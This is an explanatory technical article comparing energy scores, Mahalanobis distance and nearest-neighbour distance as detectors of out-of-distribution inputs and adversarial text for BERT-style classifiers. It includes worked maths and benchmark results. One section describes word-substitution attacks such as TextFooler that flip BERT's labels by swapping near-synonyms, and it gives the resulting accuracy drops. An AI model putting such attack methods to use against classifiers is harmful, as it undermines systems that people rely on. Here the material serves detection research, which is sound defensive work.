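# Energy scores and nearest-neighbour distances as detectors of out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial text

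## What are out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial texts, and how is a detector scored?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that a classifier's input comes from a different source than its training data. It is needed because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its classes. A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative will also label a weather report or a tax form as one or the other, often with high probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and the network assigned its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

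A detector is a second computation, usually much simpler than the classifier's, that turns each input into one number and flags the input when that number looks abnormal. Two widely used scores are computed from numbers the classifier produces on the way to its answer. The energy score uses the classifier's raw outputs, and the nearest-neighbour distance uses its internal representation of the input. Researchers have also asked whether such scores catch adversarial text, which is text altered to make the classifier err.

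### From a review to a probability

Suppose a classifier has to label an invented film review that reads, "The first half drags, but the ending is wonderful." The classifier is built on BERT, a language model from Google. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pre-trained the model on unlabelled text and found that one additional output layer was enough to adapt it to a new task. This adaptation is called fine-tuning. Here the new task is to label reviews from IMDB, a standard collection of 50,000 film reviews.

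BERT first splits the review into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and places a special classification marker in front of them. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, called a vector, that combines the token's identity, its position and the segment of the input it belongs to (*A Primer in BERTology*, 2020). The common "base" version of BERT has 12 layers and represents every token by 768 numbers. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from the whole review into each token's vector, giving more weight to the most relevant tokens. The vector for "wonderful" can therefore include information from "ending" and "but".

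After the twelfth layer, the vector at the classification marker represents the whole review. This feature vector is written $z$ below. In *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, Chiang and Lee (2022) also tried the average over all tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites evidence that the marker's vector lacks useful information from other tokens and from earlier layers, which would also be unavailable to a detector that uses only $z$.

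The output layer turns $z$ into one raw number per class, the logits, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\ell_c = w_c^\top z + b_c, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{\ell_j}}$$

Here $w_c$ and $b_c$ are weights that the classifier learned for class $c$. Suppose the review gets a logit of 2.5 for "positive" and −1.5 for "negative". The softmax then gives "positive" a probability of 0.982. This probability depends only on the gap of 4 between the logits, so logits of 12.5 and 8.5 would give the same probability. The energy score is the negative logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, so it would fall by 10.

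### Text from another source

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the classifier's training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source, and often its correct label is not among the classifier's classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the term to Hendrycks and Gimpel.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) separates the features of a text that carry information about its label (semantic features) from those that do not (background features). A semantic shift introduces classes that the model has never seen, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. A background shift changes the style or domain. For example, if a classifier for IMDB film reviews receives Goodreads book reviews, the words of praise stay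 much the same but "book" replaces "movie". Real inputs often show both shifts at once.

The request for meal vouchers has no right answer among the available classes. The book review does, and the classifier may well choose it. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on SST-2, a set of very short film reviews. The model reached 94.4% accuracy on Yelp reviews of businesses, slightly above its 93.8% on SST-2. A classifier can therefore label OOD inputs correctly. A detector that flagged every Yelp review in that experiment would correctly identify them as coming from a different source, but it would be fairly useless to anyone who wanted the labels.

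Whether two datasets count as different sources is partly a matter of convention. Chiang and Lee point out that for an IMDB classifier, SST-2 looks OOD by length but in-distribution by topic and labels. They treat any other dataset as OOD, following Hendrycks and Gimpel, who had compared IMDB with product reviews and snippets by professional critics. This rule is practical, but a detector can score well under it by detecting only differences in length or style.

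### Text altered on purpose

An adversarial text starts out as an in-distribution text. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, write $F$ for the classifier and $F^*$ for an ideal judge who always knows the true label. An altered version $x_{\text{adv}}$ of a text $x$ is then a successful adversarial example if

$$F^*(x) = F(x) \neq F(x_{\text{adv}})$$

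and if $x$ and $x_{\text{adv}}$ also pass a set of similarity checks. The classifier was right about the original, its answer has changed, and the text is supposed to mean what it meant before. In the invented review, an attacker might replace "wonderful" with "wondrous". A human reader still sees praise. If the logits move to −0.1 for "positive" and 0.2 for "negative", the classifier now answers "negative", with a probability of 0.57.

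Word-substitution attacks automate the search for such a change. They query the classifier, replace words with near-synonyms and normally stop once the label flips. An attack that stops there tends to leave its text close to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the two leading classes tie. Four attacks of this kind recur in the literature on detection:

- TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*
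- PWWS, short for Probability Weighted Word Saliency
- BAE, which uses BERT itself to generate the altered text
- TF-adj, a variant of TextFooler with stricter similarity checks

Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack BERT. On IMDB reviews, the attack reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing an average of 6.1% of the words. On short news items from the AG-News collection, it reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5% but had to change 22% of the words.

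The meaning may not survive that much editing. An attacker can change an image too slightly for people to notice, but a changed word is usually visible and may alter the sense, as Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023) note in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*. When Yoo and colleagues tried the stricter TF-adj on SST-2, it produced only about 80 successful texts from some 1,700, too few to use. Much of the success of looser attacks on very short reviews may therefore depend on substitutions that a stricter check would reject. This is why the definition requires only that the meaning is *meant* to stay the same.

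Character-level attacks misspell words by inserting, deleting or swapping letters, and sentence-level attacks rephrase whole sentences. Colombo and colleagues' benchmark of nine attacks includes character-level ones.

Some authors count adversarial text as a kind of OOD input. Chiang and Lee distinguish the two because a system should withhold its answer on an OOD input but could try to restore an adversarial text to its harmless wording and then classify it. An adversarial text is also a sign that someone is attacking the system, which its operator would want to know.

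### Two baseline scores

The oldest score in common use is softmax confidence, also called maximum softmax probability (MSP). Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline:

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_c \, p_c$$

A low value marks an input as suspect. The invented review scores 0.982 before the substitution and 0.57 after it. Hendrycks and Gimpel claim only that OOD inputs tend to get lower values than in-distribution ones, even when both are high. They caution that a value of 0.9 does not mean that the classifier is right nine times in ten, because the exponentials in the softmax turn small differences between logits into large differences in probability. The 2021 survey still called this baseline "nontrivial to surpass".

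Mahalanobis distance works on the feature vector instead. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, pass the $N$ training examples through the finished classifier, average the feature vectors $z_i$ of each class to get a centre $\mu_c$, and compute a single covariance matrix for all classes:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} (z_i - \mu_c)(z_i - \mu_c)^\top$$

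The matrix records how widely the training features spread around their class centres in each direction. The score of a new input is its squared distance to the nearest centre, scaled by that spread:

$$M(x) = \min_c \, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front, so that high values mean normal; without it, a larger value is more suspicious. Because of the scaling, points equally far from the centre can get different scores. Suppose there are only two features, which are independent and have variances of 4 and 0.25. A point 2 units from the centre along the first feature scores 4/4 = 1. A point 2 units away along the second scores 4/0.25 = 16, because training examples almost never lie that far out in that direction.

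Lee and colleagues justify the formula by linking it to the softmax. If the features of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same covariance for all classes, the class probabilities take exactly the softmax form. They conclude that the features of a softmax classifier "might also" be Gaussian, though other distributions can lead to the same probabilities. The covariance matrix is also difficult to use in practice. With 768 features, it has 295,296 distinct entries. Yoo and colleagues, who estimated a separate matrix for each class, found directions in the features of BERT and RoBERTa with almost no spread (variances around $10^{-12}$). Inverting such a matrix hugely magnifies tiny deviations in those directions.

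The two baselines can disagree completely about an input. An input far beyond any training review on the "positive" side gets a softmax confidence near 1, because confidence grows with distance from the decision boundary, but its Mahalanobis distance is large. Its nearest-neighbour distance would also be large, since that measures how far $z$ lies from individual training examples instead of from class averages.

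### Thresholds, AUROC and error rates

A score becomes a detector once someone picks a threshold. Suppose higher scores are more suspicious, four clean inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two abnormal inputs score 3.5 and 5. A threshold of 4.5 catches one abnormal input and raises no false alarms. Lowering it to 3.2 catches both but raises a false alarm on the clean input that scored 4.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, scores a detector without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the share of abnormal inputs caught against the share of clean inputs flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so it can be found by counting pairs. The abnormal input that scored 5 scored higher than all four clean inputs, and the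 one that scored 3.5 scored higher than three of them, so 7 of the 8 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.875. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1, though many papers print the figure as a percentage. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so a classifier can be confident on abnormal inputs and still give a high AUROC. The digit classifier was 91% confident on the noise images described at the start, yet softmax confidence separated them from genuine digits with an AUROC of 0.90.

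Hendrycks and Gimpel observe that AUROC also stays the same if one swaps the "positive" and "negative" classes and reverses the sign of the score. Its weakness is that it summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a detector in use has only one. Colombo and colleagues tested two versions of a Mahalanobis detector on attacks against BERT, one using the last layer's features and one using the logits. The AUROCs were close, at 88.8% and 90.1%, but with the threshold set to catch 90% of the attacks, the first version flagged 49.7% of clean texts and the second 32.3%.

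Papers therefore also report an error rate at one fixed threshold. The terminology can be confusing because work on OOD detection usually counts in-distribution inputs as the positive class, so a "false positive" is an OOD input that the detector misses. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) spells out this convention. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, then measure the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts. This share is called FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives.

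Work on adversarial text usually treats adversarial texts as the positive class. Colombo and colleagues report the share of clean texts that the detector flags when it catches 90% of adversarial ones. They too call this a false positive rate. Their false positives are false alarms, so a plainer name is the false-alarm rate at 90% detection.

One detector can have quite different values on the two measures. Given 100 clean and 100 abnormal texts, a detector with a cautious threshold might flag 5 clean texts and 60 abnormal ones. It misses the other 40 abnormal texts, so FPR95 is 40%. At a looser threshold it flags 90 abnormal texts and 30 clean ones, so the false-alarm rate at 90% detection is 30%. Lower is better for both measures, but the 40% and the 30% can't be compared with each other because the first is the share of abnormal texts missed and the second is the share of clean texts flagged.

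The convention is only a tendency, so each paper needs checking. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) is about OOD detection but counts OOD inputs as positive, so its false positive rate is a false-alarm rate. Arora and colleagues do the same with text, as does *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error. Yoo and colleagues fix the false-alarm rate at 10% and report the share of attacks caught. Lee and colleagues count normal inputs as positive for both OOD images and attacks. They report the share of abnormal inputs rejected when the detector accepts 95% of normal ones, which is 100% minus FPR95.

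Their figures for an image classifier, converted to FPR95, are 67.5% for softmax confidence and 45.5% for the plain Mahalanobis score, with photographs of objects as in-distribution inputs and pictures of house numbers as OOD inputs. A full version, which also changes each input slightly before scoring it and combines several layers, reaches 3.6%. These additions account for more of the improvement than the distance itself, so it helps to check which version a paper means by "Mahalanobis".

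A detector's score also depends on the choice of test texts. In the benchmark of Yoo and colleagues, the adversarial pool holds only successful attacks on texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. The main experiments leave out failed attacks, although a real system would receive those too. The clean pool is a random sample, and results can vary considerably with the sample. For two of the nine attacks, Colombo and colleagues saw the false-alarm rate on IMDB change by more than 30 percentage points when they drew different clean reviews.

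## How does the energy score work, and is it a measure of density?

In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed replacing softmax confidence with the energy score, which works on any trained classifier without retraining. They also claimed that energy follows the probability density of the inputs, so common kinds of input get low energy and rare kinds get high energy. The score often detects out-of-distribution images better than softmax confidence, but the density claim is much harder to defend because the usual way of training a classifier leaves part of the energy undetermined.

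### From logits to energy

For a classifier with $K$ classes and logits $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K$, the energy of an input $x$ is

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\ell_i / T}$$

The formula comes from physics, where the same quantity is the Helmholtz free energy of a system at temperature $T$. With $T = 1$, the usual setting, the sum is the denominator of the softmax. High energy suggests that an input is out-of-distribution. Liu and colleagues negate the energy in their detector, so there a low score suggests this instead.

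The largest logit, $\ell_{\max}$, dominates the sum. At $T = 1$, the negative energy lies between $\ell_{\max}$ and $\ell_{\max} + \log K$, so it exceeds the largest logit by at most 0.69 with two classes and 2.30 with ten. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes negative energy as a smooth approximation of the largest logit. Some detectors use the largest logit itself as the score.

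Taking the logarithm of the largest softmax probability gives the link to softmax confidence:

$$\log \max_c p_c = \ell_{\max} - \log \sum_{i} e^{\ell_i} = E(x) + \ell_{\max}$$

Softmax confidence therefore depends only on how far the largest logit exceeds the others. For example, inputs with logits (6, 0) and (2, −4) both have a softmax confidence of 0.9975, so no threshold on softmax confidence can separate them. Their energies are −6.00 and −2.00, so the energy score ranks the second as more likely to be out-of-distribution.

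Liu and colleagues compare two images given to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier gave a CIFAR-10 photograph a softmax confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. By the identity above, their largest logits must have been about 11.19 and 7.10, so nearly all of the difference in energy comes from the difference in the largest logit.

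### The argument for density

Any function that assigns a number to each input can define a probability density, provided the total can be scaled to 1:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the scaling constant. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to classifiers in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, treating $e^{\ell_y}/Z$ as the joint probability of an input and a label $y$. Summing over the labels gives a density for the input alone, and its logarithm is $-E(x) - \log Z$. Since $Z$ is the same for every input, ranking inputs by energy is equivalent to ranking them by this density, as *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) also notes. *ETran* (2023), which uses energy to choose among pre-trained models, uses this result to show that the logarithm of softmax confidence equals $-\log p(x) + \ell_{\max} - \log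 Z$, and concludes that softmax confidence is poorly aligned with density.

So far this only relabels the logits. An untrained network's logits define a density in the same way, and that density is unrelated to any data. Calling the energy score a measure of density is informative only if training makes the density defined by the logits resemble the distribution of the training inputs.

Liu and colleagues argue that it does. Classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for an input with true label $y$ is

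$$L = -\ell_y + \log \sum_{j} e^{\ell_j}$$

A training step raises the true label's logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lowers every other logit in proportion to its probability $p_j$. The true label usually has the largest logit, and the largest logit largely determines the energy, so training should lower the energy of in-distribution inputs.

The argument is sound but limited. If the logits could move freely, a small step would lower the energy whenever $p_y > \sum_j p_j^2$, which holds whenever the true class has the largest logit. For example, if the logits are (1, 0) and the first class is correct, a step of size 1 moves them to (1.27, −0.27) and lowers the energy from −1.31 to −1.46.

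A density has to add up to 1, so it can rise in one place only by falling somewhere else. Grathwohl and colleagues write out the gradient for fitting a density. One part lowers the energy of the training example, and the other raises the energy of inputs drawn from the model's own distribution. Cross-entropy has no equivalent of the second part, so when a classifier trains on film reviews, nothing in the loss prevents the energy of tax forms from falling as well.

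### What cross-entropy leaves undetermined

There is a more basic problem. If the same amount $c$ is added to every logit of an input, the loss does not change:

$$-(\ell_y + c) + \log \sum_j e^{\ell_j + c} = -\ell_y + \log \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every logit lowers the energy by $c$ without changing the loss. For example, the logits (6, 0) have an energy 4 lower than (2, −4), but both incur the same loss whichever class is correct.

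The gradient shows the same thing. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\ell_j$ is $p_j - 1$ for the true class and $p_j$ for the others. The probabilities sum to 1, so the derivatives sum to zero. If the first class is correct, both example inputs have the gradient (−0.0025, 0.0025). Training pushes the first logit up and the second down by the same amount, so it doesn't directly push their average in either direction.

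The shift can also differ from input to input. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) show that any classifier can be given any chosen energy on each input, without changing its class probabilities, by adding the same amount to all of that input's logits. They use this in a proof about fine-tuning, but it also rebuts the claim that energy measures density, though they don't present it that way. Two classifiers can agree on every prediction, have the same loss on every input and still rank the inputs by energy in opposite orders, in which case their energies can't both measure the density of the data.

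Grathwohl and colleagues had already noticed this freedom in the logits. They used it to define a density and added a separate training term to fit that density to the data.

In an actual network, the shifts are not arbitrary. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the output weights $w_c$ also sum to zero across the classes, so the sum of these weights keeps its initial value. If training includes weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the sum shrinks towards zero. An input's average logit then depends on this sum and on the feature vector $z$. It might correlate with how familiar the input is, but the loss does not require it to.

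If the average logit of a two-class classifier were the same for all inputs, energy would depend only on the gap between the two logits. As the gap widened, energy would steadily fall and softmax confidence would steadily rise, so the two scores would rank all inputs identically and have the same AUROC. Any advantage of energy over softmax confidence in a positive-or-negative review classifier must therefore come from the average logit, which cross-entropy does not constrain. With more classes, energy can also differ between inputs that have the same confidence and the same average logit, because the remaining logits can be spread out in different ways.

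### Would a better density help?

Energy does not seem to work by tracking density. If it did, a model trained to fit the density should be a better detector. Grathwohl and colleagues trained such a model, JEM, to both classify CIFAR-10 images and fit their density. Its log density detected pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.93 for softmax confidence from an ordinary classifier. Liu and colleagues report 0.91 for the energy of an ordinary classifier with no density training.

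JEM is difficult to train, and its density estimates may be poor. But Glow, a generative model whose density can be calculated exactly, did far worse in the same comparison. Its AUROC was 0.05, meaning it gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs in about 95% of pairs. Liu and colleagues cite the unreliability of generative models as a reason to use a classifier instead. That is a good reason, but it weakens any justification of the classifier's energy that relies on its supposed agreement with density.

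Bitterwolf and colleagues offer an explanation for such failures. They prove that ranking inputs by their exact density is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal discriminator between the training data and uniform noise. Being able to tell photographs of animals from noise does not help much in telling them from photographs of other things.

### Why the score works in practice

The more modest explanation is that familiar inputs tend to produce a larger top logit than unfamiliar ones, and energy preserves this information while softmax confidence discards it. This tendency is empirical, so it can fail for a particular classifier or kind of input.

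An experiment with the temperature $T$ is consistent with this explanation. As $T$ grows, the energy approaches $-T \log K$ minus the average logit, so the top logit loses its extra influence. Liu and colleagues raised $T$ from 1 to 1,000 and found that FPR95 got worse. They recommend leaving $T$ at 1, which also removes the need to tune it.

The size of a logit can also mislead. *TriScore* (2026) observes that some classes receive larger logits than others across all in-distribution data, an artifact of training. Inputs assigned to such a class look familiar even when the evidence for them is no stronger. To correct this, *TriScore* subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy. It subtracts the same averages from every input's logits, so it corrects differences between classes but not the shift that varies from input to input.

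Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied the energy formula to every layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, using the layer's activations in place of the logits. Some hidden layers separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than the logits did, but in some of these layers the OOD images had lower energy than the familiar ones. The formula evidently does not inherently give familiar inputs low energy. The best hidden layer reached an average AUROC of 96.0% on images very unlike CIFAR-10, compared with 91.2% for the logits, but Guglielmo and Masana had to use the OOD test data to identify that layer and to determine whether high or low energy indicated an OOD image.

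### Results without retraining

Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on six sets of OOD images. All figures are percentages.

| OOD images | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LSUN, cropped scenes | 30.80 | 8.26 | 95.65 | 98.35 |
| LSUN, resized scenes | 52.15 | 27.58 | 91.37 | 94.24 |
| iSUN, scenes | 56.03 | 33.68 | 89.83 | 92.62 |
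| Places365, scenes | 59.48 | 40.14 | 88.20 | 89.89 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 48.49 | 35.59 | 91.89 | 90.96 |
| Textures | 59.28 | 52.79 | 88.50 | 85.22 |
| Average | 51.04 | 33.01 | 90.90 | 91.88 |

The paper's abstract emphasises the 18-percentage-point drop in average FPR95. Average AUROC rose by less than one point, and on Textures and SVHN it fell even though FPR95 improved. Energy misses fewer textures at the FPR95 threshold, so its lower AUROC must come from missing more of them at stricter thresholds. Some texture images therefore have energies well within the range of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

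The gain was also smaller on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Average FPR95 fell from 80.41% to 73.60%, so almost three quarters of the OOD images still went undetected.

A recent test outside the usual benchmarks was less favourable. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a network to classify photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases, then tested it on cars, textures and flowers. Energy and softmax confidence performed almost identically, with AUROCs of 0.516 and 0.482 on cars, 0.777 and 0.775 on textures, and 0.404 and 0.415 on flowers. Both scores did worse than chance on flowers, meaning that a flower typically scored as more familiar than an apple leaf. This is one network and one dataset, but it shows that the top-logit regularity can fail badly.

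### Blind spots in the last layer

Energy can only register what reaches the logits. Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024), in *FEVER-OOD*, describe two weaknesses that follow from this.

When there are more features than classes, the feature vector $z$ can move in some directions without changing any logit. These directions form the null space of the last layer's weight matrix. With $d$ features and $K$ classes, the null space has at least $d - K$ dimensions. Suppose a network has three features and two logits, which equal the first two features. Inputs with the features (6, 0, 0) and (6, 0, 50) then have the same energy, although their feature vectors are 50 units apart.

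For a BERT classifier with 768 features and two classes, there are at least 766 dimensions of feature space along which changes don't affect the logits, and so don't affect the energy score. If an OOD input's features differed from a training input's in a random direction, on average only about 0.3% of the squared distance would lie in directions that affect the logits. Softmax confidence also misses these changes, and it doesn't respond to adding the same constant to every logit. Distances between feature vectors, including nearest-neighbour distance, do reflect differences in those dimensions.

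The other weakness is that the energy barely changes when $z$ moves in a direction that has little effect on the logits. The smallest singular value of the weight matrix, $\sigma_{\min}$, measures how strongly the layer responds in its least sensitive direction outside the null space. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.01, moving $z$ by 100 units in that direction changes the logit vector by a distance of only 1.

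Isaac-Medina and colleagues propose adding a linear layer that reduces the number of features before the logits, and a training penalty that keeps $\sigma_{\min}$ large. They tested both on detectors that already train with artificial outliers, so the results don't show how these changes would affect the plain energy score. With one such detector on CIFAR-10, reducing 128 features to 96 and adding the penalty lowered average FPR95 from 33.30% to 25.48%. Reducing them to 10, the number of classes, without the penalty raised it to 37.18%.

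The pattern was different on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, where cutting the features from 512 to 100 lowered FPR95 from 39.98% to 35.60%, while the penalty without the extra layer raised it to 65.90%. These results all come from a single random seed, and the table lists only the best penalty strength for CIFAR-10.

The extra layer also probably doesn't remove the blind spot. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, and the combined layer still maps the original features to only $K$ logits, so its null space is at least as large as before. Where the extra layer helps, it presumably does so by changing what the network learns. The mathematical argument about the null space still holds, but these experiments don't show how many OOD inputs go undetected because of it.

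### Fine-tuning with two margins

Liu and colleagues also propose training the classifier further so that energy becomes a better detector. This requires a collection of outliers, which are inputs known not to belong to the training distribution. The method adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\max(0,\; E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\max(0,\; m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2\big]$$

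The first term penalises in-distribution inputs whose energy is above the margin $m_{\text{in}}$, and the second penalises outliers whose energy is below the margin $m_{\text{out}}$. The penalty pushes the two groups apart only if $m_{\text{in}}$ is lower than $m_{\text{out}}$.

The main text of the paper appears to swap $m_{\text{in}}$ and $m_{\text{out}}$. It lists candidate values of −3 to −7 for $m_{\text{in}}$ and −15 to −27 for $m_{\text{out}}$. Appendix B gives the values that worked best as $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, with $m_{\text{out}} = -5$ for both, and these fit the formula. With the appendix values for CIFAR-10, the photograph with an energy of −11.19 would incur a penalty of about 139, and the house number at −7.11 would incur about 4.5 if it were a training outlier. Anyone who reimplemented the method with the ranges in the main text would get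 no penalty for either image, so the penalty would not push their energies apart during fine-tuning.

This penalty depends on the value of the energy, so adding a constant to all the logits changes the loss. Fine-tuning therefore constrains the overall level of the logits, which cross-entropy alone does not.

Liu and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of web images, as outliers, after removing the images that also appear in CIFAR. Ten passes of fine-tuning took about six minutes on one GPU. On CIFAR-10, average FPR95 fell to 3.32%. Outlier Exposure, an earlier method that trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it receives an outlier, reached 8.53% with the same outliers. On CIFAR-100, average FPR95 was 47.55% with energy fine-tuning and 58.10% with Outlier Exposure. Classification accuracy hardly changed. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned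 each model only once, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what the fine-tuned energy measures. If training minimises the loss perfectly, the energy of an input is

$$E^*(x) = m_{\text{out}} - p(\text{in} \mid x)\,(m_{\text{out}} - m_{\text{in}})$$

where $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ is the probability that the input came from the training data and not from the outlier collection. With the CIFAR-10 margins, an input that certainly belongs to the training data gets −23, a certain outlier gets −5, and an input that could equally well be either gets −14. The fine-tuned energy therefore reflects a ratio of two densities, that of the training data and that of the outliers. A different outlier collection would give a different score.

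Their experiments support this. With OpenImages, another large photo collection, as the outliers, energy fine-tuning had an average FPR95 of 18.59% for CIFAR-10, compared with 15.20% for Outlier Exposure and 53.01% for the softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier. It detected scenes and noise almost perfectly, but when the OOD images came from CIFAR-100, which closely resembles CIFAR-10, its FPR95 was 65.60%, worse than the ordinary classifier's 60.43%.

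Bitterwolf and colleagues also retested Liu and colleagues' published models on a different selection of OOD images. Energy fine-tuning did slightly worse than Outlier Exposure for CIFAR-10 (9.01% against 8.27%) and slightly better for CIFAR-100 (32.95% against 34.89%). Its large advantage in the original paper seems to depend on the test images and the training set-up.

In Shah's apple-leaf experiment, by contrast, fine-tuning raised the AUROC for detecting flowers from 0.404, which is worse than chance, to 0.952, and lowered balanced accuracy by about one percentage point. Outlier Exposure reached 0.826. Shah fine-tuned with 1,600 outlier images and set the two margins to the median energies that the network already gave to leaves and to outliers, instead of copying the published values. A simpler method, training a network with a sixth class for outliers, reached 0.999 on flowers. Shah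 treats this result as an upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking because the method needs labelled outliers, but energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 images and needed the same labels.

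## How does nearest-neighbour distance work, and when does it beat the other scores?

A nearest-neighbour detector flags an input when its feature vector is far from those of the training examples. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, describe their study as the first to show that this method can detect out-of-distribution inputs to deep classifiers. In their experiments, it worked only when they ignored the lengths of the feature vectors and compared their directions.

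### The algorithm

The detector needs a finished classifier and the examples that trained it. Each training example passes through the network once, and the detector divides its feature vector $z$ by its length and stores the result:

$$u = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

A new input gets the same treatment. The detector then measures the distance from its scaled vector $u$ to every stored vector and sorts the stored vectors from closest to farthest. The score is the distance to the $k$-th one:

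$$r_k(x) = \lVert u - u_{(k)} \rVert$$

A large $r_k$ is suspicious. Sun and colleagues negate the distance, so in their paper low values are suspicious. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts a high share of familiar inputs, typically 95%, which requires no OOD examples. The familiar inputs used to set the threshold should not be among the stored ones, because a stored example is its own nearest neighbour, at distance 0.

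Every scaled vector has length 1, so the distance between two of them depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them. The distance is $2\sin(\theta/2)$, which is 0 for vectors in the same direction and 2 for vectors in opposite directions.

With two features, the stored vectors lie on a circle. Suppose six training examples lie at 0, 5, 10, 90, 95 and 100 degrees, and $k = 2$. For a test input at 8 degrees, the closest stored vector is 2 degrees away and the second closest is 3, so the score is $2\sin(1.5°) = 0.05$. For a test input at 50 degrees, the two closest stored vectors are both 40 degrees away, so the score is $2\sin(20°) = 0.68$. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector would accept the first input and flag the second.

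Mahalanobis distance can miss a gap like the one around 50 degrees because it summarises each class by an average and a spread. Suppose the features of one class form two clumps, at −1 and +1 along a single direction. The class average is 0, so an input at 0 gets a Mahalanobis distance of zero although no training example is near it. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on their networks' features and found that those of each class did not follow a Gaussian distribution. With thousands of examples, such a test can reject the Gaussian for small departures that hardly affect detection, so the result alone doesn't show that Mahalanobis distance will fail.

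The nearest-neighbour distance also reflects changes that don't affect the logits. The earlier feature vectors (6, 0, 0) and (6, 0, 50) have the same energy but are 1.33 apart after scaling.

### Choosing k

With $k = 1$, a single stray training example can hide an OOD input. If the circle had a mislabelled or atypical training example at 50 degrees, a test input there would score 0. With $k = 2$ it would still score 0.68. But $k$ can also be too large. With $k = 4$, the fourth neighbour of the input at 8 degrees is in the other cluster, so this familiar input scores 1.31 and looks more suspicious than the input at 50 degrees, which scores only 0.77.

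Sun and colleagues tried ten values of $k$ from 1 to 5,000 on validation data and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. These choices follow no obvious rule, since they equal 1% of the 5,000 training images in a CIFAR-10 class, 40% of a CIFAR-100 class and about 100% of an ImageNet class. When Sun and colleagues kept only a random 1% of the ImageNet training set, the best $k$ fell in proportion, to 10. Averaging the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours worked about as well as using the distance to the $k$-th alone.

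### Why the features must have length 1

Sun and colleagues tested their ImageNet detector without the scaling step and report that scaling improved FPR95 by 61.05%. The scaled detector had an FPR95 of 38.47%, so the unscaled one must have been at about 99%, whether the improvement is in percentage points or relative. That is slightly worse than the 95% that random scores would give.

Unscaled distances can rank images wrongly because familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors than OOD images, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Suppose a familiar image and its nearest training example both have feature vectors of length 20, 30 degrees apart. The distance between them is 10.4. An OOD image has a vector of length 5, and its nearest training example has length 10 and lies 60 degrees away. That distance is only 8.7, so the OOD image looks more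 familiar. After scaling every vector to length 1, the distances are 0.52 for the familiar image and 1.00 for the OOD image, so the familiar image is correctly ranked as closer.

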